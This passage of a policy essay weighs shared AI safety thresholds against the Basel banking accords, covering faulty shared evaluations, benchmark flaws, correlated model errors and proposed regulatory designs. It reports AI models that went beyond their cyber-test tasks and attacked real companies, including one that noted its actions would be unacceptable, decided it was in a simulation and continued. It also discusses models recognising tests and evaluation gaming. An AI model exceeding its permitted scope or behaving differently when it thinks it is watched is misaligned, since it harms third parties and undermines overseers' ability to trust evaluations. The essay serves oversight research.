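Outsiders still do not know how many developers the fault affected. In late July, Irregular told the developers it knew were affected, but Google confirmed its case only in September, after a newspaper had reported it. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google did not confirm the case sooner because, it said, its safety checks had worked as intended. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular declined to say whether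 other clients had the same problem.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning, but a newer research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Google says Gemini stopped in each of its three cases. These differences therefore limited the harm from the shared fault, although Anthropic cautions that its incidents were not a controlled comparison.

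A badly built test environment can also distort the capability scores that developers compare with their thresholds. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target it was supposed to attack. A model that cannot reach its target will fail the test however skilled it is. If several developers used the same environment, all their models could look less dangerous than they are. In their accounts of the break-ins, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) do not say whether any scores were wrong.

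The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident, caused instead by the design of its test. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet so that they could find tools as a real attacker would, but had not told them clearly what they could use the connection for. OpenAI reports that the institute found 19 cases in which models went beyond their task. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour.

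The AI Security Institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests in real time. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that it could resume most of its work only around the end of September. Anthropic had stopped its own cyber evaluations on 23 July, and Irregular had paused the tests in which OpenAI's models broke out. Two large developers lost part of their evidence about dangerous capabilities in the same weeks. If developers had to pass a test before releasing a model, they would have to wait during such a period, and those under commercial pressure might ask for an exemption.

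### Common tests with faults in them

Developers also share public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that anyone can use to score a model. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time the standard test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138 had checks that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

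That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore have scored as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. The two faults do not reliably cancel out, because the second varies with what each model has memorised.

The fault was in the test itself, so every developer that reported a score on it relied on the same faulty checks, whatever its own standards. The damage to safety decisions was probably small, because coding ability is only indirectly related to most dangerous capabilities and developers use many other tests. The damage would be larger if a regulator wrote a benchmark of this kind into law. Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators to the compute threshold, and a fault in one of them would affect the classification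 of every model on the European market.

### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation is useful only if a model behaves in it as it would in ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 83%, and a human comparison group scored 92%.

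Newer models also reason during tests about whether their environment is real, and they can mistake a real one for a simulation. In one of the Irregular cases, Anthropic's Mythos 5 correctly noted that its actions would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026, and continued.

A common threshold could be unreliable because a model may behave more cautiously when it recognises a test than it does in use. If many developers use similar tests, their models could learn to recognise the same signs, such as invented company names or unusually tidy files, and all of them might then look safer than they are. This shared error would come partly from the artificial tests and partly from the similarity of the models. The study shows that models can tell tests from real use, but not that they behave differently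 as a result.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies make more similar errors than their separate ownership suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

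This matters for evaluation because developers often use one language model to grade another. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong. If the grader's errors are independent of the model's, the grader might get 20 of those questions wrong too and choose the same wrong answer on a third of them, so it would pass about 7 mistakes as correct. If the two models tend to get the same questions wrong, the grader might get 50 of the 100 wrong and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, so it would pass 30 mistakes.

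Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models acting as graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Adding a grader from another company is therefore a weaker check than it appears. A common rule requiring two graders would not solve the problem unless it also required a test of how different they were.

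Here the cause is the models' similarity, which can arise without a common rule or a shared contractor. The most likely reason for this similarity is that developers train on much of the same public text with similar methods, although the comparison of errors does not by itself establish this. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures for current models may differ.

### Banks that rely on the same AI models

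Financial regulators worry that AI could bring back the selling loop that critics described in 2000. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, warned in October 2025 that if too many institutions use the same AI models and specialised hardware, they could act as a herd. The board also said there was "little empirical evidence that AI-driven market correlations affect market outcomes", according to Insurance Journal.

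The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because few authorities are looking for it. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) includes a survey with 28 responses, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Many authorities asked banks about AI from outside suppliers, but only a few collected data on whether AI led institutions to trade alike. Fewer than half collected any AI data every year, and none did so more often.

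Even counting the banks that use the same model is difficult, because some banks that buy and adapt a model report it as an outside model and others report it as their own. If ten banks adapt one supplier's model and five report it as their own, a supervisor who counts outside models will find only five banks that depend on the supplier, although a fault in the original could affect all ten.

A failure of this kind would probably do limited harm for now. The FSB found that financial institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently seldom used it for critical work. Cheaper open-weight models and more competition in hardware could also give banks more choice. But some large technology companies now supply both models and computing infrastructure, so a bank that changes its model may still depend on the same company.

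The common cause of failure here would be the supplier, the similarity of the models, or both. A supervisor who examines banks one at a time could approve the same AI model at each of them, even though bank capital rules do not require banks to buy the same one.

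## Basel as a model and as a warning for common AI rules

Several writers want governments to adapt bank capital rules for AI developers, partly because those rules are now meant to address risks that many firms share. Few of these writers have asked whether the resulting AI rules would repeat the Basel accords' mistakes.

### Proposals that copy Basel

In January 2024 Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, offered financial regulation as an example for AI, saying governments could draw "to a certain extent" on their experience of cooperating on financial stability (Prakash, 2024, *AI’s impact and lack of coordinated regulation*). Nairametrics' *Global banking watchdog warns on AI ahead of World Economic Forum* (2024) reports that he also saw common agreements becoming harder to reach. His argument is good evidence that supervisors can keep working together through a crisis.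 It is much weaker evidence that they agree on the right rules, which they often failed to do before 2007.

In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala proposes that countries keep their own laws but share definitions of unacceptable risk and recognise one another's safety certificates. Each developer would keep a "governance passport", an auditable record of how it trained, tested and monitored a model. Marwala cites the Basel accords and the standard shipping container as earlier cases of countries aligning their standards. The container was easier to standardise because anyone can check its dimensions with a tape measure. A country that recognises a foreign certificate for an AI model also accepts any errors in the tests behind it.

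The accords spread because a small group of countries with most of the world's international banking agreed first, after bank failures had shown them what to prevent. A small group of countries also leads in AI, but they agree less about the danger. Luke Budka, an AI director at a consultancy, told Retail Banker International that he expects no global consensus because some countries want to encourage innovation and others want to lock AI down.

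*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal, matching six bank rules with AI rules. It covers the AI systems that developers use internally, which are often more capable than the released versions and mostly fall outside current law. A government office would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches from all developers. It could then notice patterns that no single company sees, such as the same trick getting round safeguards at two of them.

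| Rule for banks | Mehta's version for AI | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| Capital in proportion to risk | Stricter controls for riskier systems | Nothing comparable |
| Surcharge on the largest banks | Strictest rules for the most important developers | The EU's category of models with systemic risk |
| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten when capabilities advance quickly | Nothing comparable |
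| Public disclosure | Published compute use, test results and incidents | Developers' own reports and some EU duties |
| "Living wills", plans for closing a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model | Some earlier company promises to pause |
| Technical experts at central banks | Technical experts in government | Institutes in the UK and US, and the EU's AI Office |

The last two rows belong to the wider reforms after 2008 rather than to Basel III itself.

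### Three measures in place of capital

Mehta's scheme would set the controls on each system using three measures:

- Effective compute-at-risk is training compute × autonomy × reach. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry.
- Cumulative red-team hours count the time experts spend trying to make the system misbehave. An hour counts for less if the expert depends on the developer or has limited access.
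- The alignment robustness score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the system behaves safely under hostile prompts and in long tasks.

Mehta works through the example of an imaginary research agent that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so its autonomy could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85 and its reach from 0.10 to 0.25. Mehta uses the top of each range, which penalizes the developer for withholding information.

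| Measure | Calculation | Result | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-risk | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Red-team hours | (1,200 × 0.3 × 1.0) + (400 × 0.7 × 0.7) + (80 × 1.0 × 0.4) | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Robustness score | Standard set of tests | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The first bracket in the second row is for the developer's own team, whose 1,200 hours count as 360 because the team is not independent. With these results, the developer would have to stop the agent from writing to software that other systems use. The developer also could not give the agent more users or tools and would need an independent evaluation.

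The numbers are placeholders, and nobody has tried the scheme. It would give developers the same chance to game the rules that banks had. If this developer persuaded the scorer that the agent's reach was at most 0.19, its compute-at-risk would fall to 4.8 × 10²⁵ and it would leave the strictest tier. It could also pass the 1,000-hour mark by adding about 1,400 hours from its own team, with no more outside testing. Mehta calls gaming the most structurally important of his seven failure modes and considers the parallel with Basel exact. He proposes standard tables for assigning the factors, publication of both the developer's score and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties.

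A second weakness is that the scale moves with the industry. If every developer gave its systems twice as much autonomy, the most autonomous system would still score 1 and nobody's compute-at-risk would rise. Mehta sees the moving scale as an advantage. But his signal for tightening controls across the industry relies partly on the same scores, so it could fail to reflect such a change unless his other tests detected it.

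Mehta also lists as failure modes industry influence over regulators, governments that misuse the reports, compliance costs that only large companies can afford, countries that stay outside the scheme, research that moves underground, and developers who rush to pass a milestone before the controls tighten. He does not list the risk that a common measure is wrong for everyone. The robustness score would come from one standing set of tests, so a flaw in those tests would distort every developer's score at once. Mehta does name shared tests among the links through which trouble could spread between developers.

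Mehta does answer the broader objection that ratios and tiers could look more rigorous than they are. He would treat his measures as hypotheses and test them in exercises before relying on them. This is sensible for a pilot, but regulators would find it harder to drop a measure once companies had planned around it.

### Basel as a warning

Few writers on AI use Basel as a warning. Christina Parajon Skinner comes closest, in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) that aims to offer "cautionary tales" from finance. She worries that unelected officials write standards that end up in national law, and that the public cannot find out who sits in their working groups. This secrecy makes it easier for outside interests to capture the process. She does not discuss shared risk models.

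Other sceptics doubt that finance is the right example. Suneet Muru, an analyst at GlobalData, told Retail Banker International that financial regulators mainly protected an existing system from shocks, whereas AI regulators have to steer a new technology. An article in Lawfare borrows a different institution from finance, the self-regulatory organisation, in which an industry writes its own binding rules under government supervision. The Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary body to which most leading AI developers already belong, could take on this role. It might act faster than a committee of governments, but it could spread a mistaken rule just as widely, and the companies would be writing their own rules.

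The warning that common AI rules could cause a common failure therefore comes mainly from Romano, Persaud and other critics of bank regulation. It applies to AI only as far as developers resemble banks in the ways that worried those critics.

### What carries over from banking

AI developers, like banks with internal models, produce many of the measurements that determine how strictly regulators treat them. A developer has a reason to prefer a low result, as did the German banks that underestimated defaults, because a high one can delay a release. Researchers could detect the banks' bias because some borrowers defaulted every year. Severe AI accidents are much rarer, so a bias in estimates of their likelihood could go undetected for longer. Capability scores are easier to check because an outsider with enough access can repeat the test on the same model.

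Developers may also try to stay just under a threshold, as banks did when they renewed 364-day credit lines. For example, a developer could stop training a model just before it reaches the EU's compute threshold to avoid the presumption of systemic risk. This matters little for the most capable models, which are far above the threshold.

A developer could also avoid a rule more subtly by choosing which test scores to report. Imagine that a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and that a model's true success rate is 52%. The model has about a 31% chance of scoring below 50 by luck. If the developer runs five tests with fresh tasks and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to 84%. Regulators could prevent this by making developers register each test before they run it.

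AI developers can share a blind spot even when they are all honest. A developer that runs a faulty common test will get a faulty result however careful it is, just as no bank could correct the Committee's mortgage correlation by improving its own estimates.

Slow amendment would be a bigger problem for AI than it was for banks. If developers halve the compute they need for a given capability every year, after four years a model just below an unchanged compute threshold will be as capable as one that used 16 times as much compute at the start. The Basel Committee took four years to agree on the output floor, one of its quicker corrections. Mehta thinks AI capabilities change over weeks to quarters, compared with several years for a credit cycle.

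### Where the comparison fails

AI developers have no close equivalent of the selling loop. When one bank sells an asset, its price falls for every bank that holds it. A developer that withdraws a model does not make other models more dangerous, and its competitors may gain customers. A release by one developer does press the others to release sooner, but a common threshold does not force them into that race the way a common VaR limit can force banks to sell.

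Capital has no direct counterpart in AI rules either. It covers a loss from any cause, including a mistake in the rule itself, so a bank that underestimated its mortgage losses can still pay for them with capital it held against company loans. Testing prevents harm only if the testers look for the right dangers. A regulator could make developers set aside money in proportion to the risk of their models. This would give them a reason to build safer models and help compensate victims, but the money could not stop an epidemic. Mehta adds that a central bank can lend to banks in a panic, while no similar remedy exists for an AI system that has spread out of control. Developers can switch off a model on their own servers, but they cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

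The AI industry is also much more concentrated than banking. Hernández de Cos (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, explains that high fixed costs and economies of scale favour a few very large firms in a handful of jurisdictions. Regulators could examine each of these firms closely and would have less need for a formula like Basel's, which has to suit thousands of banks. But they would learn less from comparing firms, because they might have only ten developers to study, far fewer than the 231 American banks that Erel and colleagues could compare. Separate national rules would also add little variety if only a few countries had leading developers.

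The most important difference is that one AI failure may be enough to cause grave harm. In the earlier example of five banks, making them independent almost removed the chance that all would fail together but raised the chance of at least one failure from 1% to 4.9%. That is worthwhile for banks, because the economy can usually cope with a single failure. But if five AI developers each independently have a 1% chance of releasing a model that helps someone start a deadly epidemic, the 4.9% chance of at least one release is what matters. The group is safer if the developers share a blind spot than if each has its own, as long as the chance for each one stays at 1%.

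For the gravest harms, this reverses the argument that different rules make the system safer. Variety between developers does not help if any one of them can cause the disaster, but testing each model in different ways does, because a second test can catch what the first missed. The banking argument still applies to lesser harms such as faulty software, since customers can switch to another developer if it does not have the same fault.

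### The case for common thresholds

Without common thresholds, developers could move to countries with lax rules. Marwala compares them to merchants who docked further along the coast to avoid a king's tax, though he names no developer that has moved. Skinner likewise puts regulatory arbitrage first among the reasons for international financial bodies. Moving an AI company would be harder than booking a bank loan abroad, because the company needs data centres, chips and specialised staff. The EU also applies its rules to models on its market wherever their developers are based. But a developer could still use a dangerous model internally or release it only outside the EU, and the harm could cross borders.

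Different thresholds and tests also make results hard to compare. If one model solves 40% of its developer's hacking tasks and another solves 60% of a different set, nobody can tell from these scores which is more dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) therefore urges developers and researchers to converge on the most useful risk assessments and evaluations, and to update them regularly. Separate rules can also hurt small companies. Marwala points out that start-ups, unlike large firms, often cannot pay specialists to deal with dozens of national regimes.

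These are good arguments for a common minimum and at least one common test, but they do not require every test to be the same. Hernández de Cos (2026), in *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks*, describes the Basel framework as a minimum that countries can and should exceed. A developer could likewise run one shared test so that outsiders can compare models, and several different ones to find dangers the shared test misses.

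### A simple limit beside the detailed one

Basel III added a leverage ratio alongside the risk-weighted ratio so that each could make up for the other's faults. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine fixed limits with estimates of probability. An AI rule could do the same by requiring an outside evaluation of every model above a compute threshold, even if the developer's own tests found no danger.

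The bank evidence supports using a simple limit as a second check rather than a replacement, because neither capital ratio predicted failure better for every group of banks.

The main drawback is that firms may neglect their own measurements. *FRTB internal models in fight for survival*, an article on Risk.net, reports that the output floor has led large banks to consider dropping their models. Risk.net also cites risk modellers who believe the rush to standard methods makes herding worse. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* claims that the Committee's ultimate aim was to get rid of internal models for loans. AI regulators should want to avoid this, because a developer knows its model well and may find dangers that an outside test misses. Extra measures also make rules longer, and the Basel framework already runs to about 1,850 pages.

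### Independent re-measurement

Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers estimate the risks of their models, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with thresholds they set in advance. The evidence from banks supports this option most strongly of the five, because the German study and the European Central Bank's reviews both suggest that errors in banks' models mostly lowered their capital requirements.

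The central bank's reviews took about five years, while AI developers may replace a model within months. Regulators would therefore have to repeat the most important tests before release and check the rest at random. Comparing developers only with one another would not reveal a bias they all shared, just as the Basel Committee's comparison of banks with the median could not.

Outside testers also need good access. On Mehta's illustrative scale, an hour with full access to a model's internal workings counts five times as much as an hour of sending it ordinary requests. But such access exposes trade secrets and gives thieves more places to steal the model from. A regulator that relied on a single testing organisation would also create a new shared blind spot.

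### Several evaluators with different methods

Suppose an evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. Three evaluators whose errors are independent will all miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes all three miss it, and each still has a 20% chance of missing it overall, all three will miss it 5.4% of the time. Adding a fourth evaluator exposed to the same possible flaw would lower this only to 5.1%.

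Regulators therefore need evidence that the evaluators make different mistakes. Danielsson's four risk models used different methods, yet all underestimated the risk of Microsoft shares. A regulator could give every evaluator the same set of AI models with known dangerous abilities and record what each evaluator missed. It could then choose evaluators that did not miss the same things, even if one is slightly less accurate than an evaluator it rejected.

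The developer must not be free to choose which evaluator's result counts, or it will choose the most lenient. Requiring every evaluator to clear a model lowers the chance of missing an unsafe one, but it raises the chance of a false alarm. If three independent evaluators each have a 10% chance of a false alarm, a safe model has a 27% chance of being delayed by at least one of them. Using several evaluators also means more fees and wider access to the model.

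### Expiry dates

Some Basel rules, such as the low risk weight for mortgages, stayed in force after the conditions that made them reasonable had changed. The Committee has had a programme for evaluating its post-crisis reforms since 2019, and Hernández de Cos wants such reviews to start without a preferred result. But a review changes nothing if the members then fail to agree, as happened with government debt. An expiry date forces them to decide, because the rule lapses unless they renew it.

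Mehta would review his reporting rules at least once a year and add a faster procedure for new kinds of danger. He would also make legislatures renew the regulator's powers periodically, mainly to protect developers and the public from a government that abuses those powers.

Opponents can remove an expiring rule by blocking its renewal. American banks delayed and weakened the Basel III proposals even without that advantage. Regulators could reduce this risk by making the fallback stricter than the current rule. For example, a compute threshold might fall by half every year unless regulators reviewed and renewed it. Developers would then have a reason to want the review, although the lower threshold would cover more harmless models if regulators were late. Frequent changes would also make results harder to compare from year to year.

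### National departures with published reasons

Countries in an AI agreement could set stricter rules than the minimum without asking permission, as Spain and Portugal did with conduits. A country that wanted a weaker rule would have to publish its evidence and estimate how much each large developer would gain from it.

The Basel Committee already has part of this system. According to Skinner, teams from several jurisdictions grade how well a member has applied the standards and publish the results. The grades can embarrass a country but are not binding, and they did not stop US regulators from proposing many departures from Basel III in 2026.

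Weaker rules would be more dangerous for AI than for banks if a single release could cause a disaster, because one lenient country could undo the others' caution. Published reasons might also show attackers where a test is weak, so regulators would have to keep some details confidential. Countries would also learn less than Romano hoped, because few of them have leading developers to compare. A weaker rule is easiest to defend for harms that a country can contain and reverse, such as mistakes by a chatbot in its own public services.
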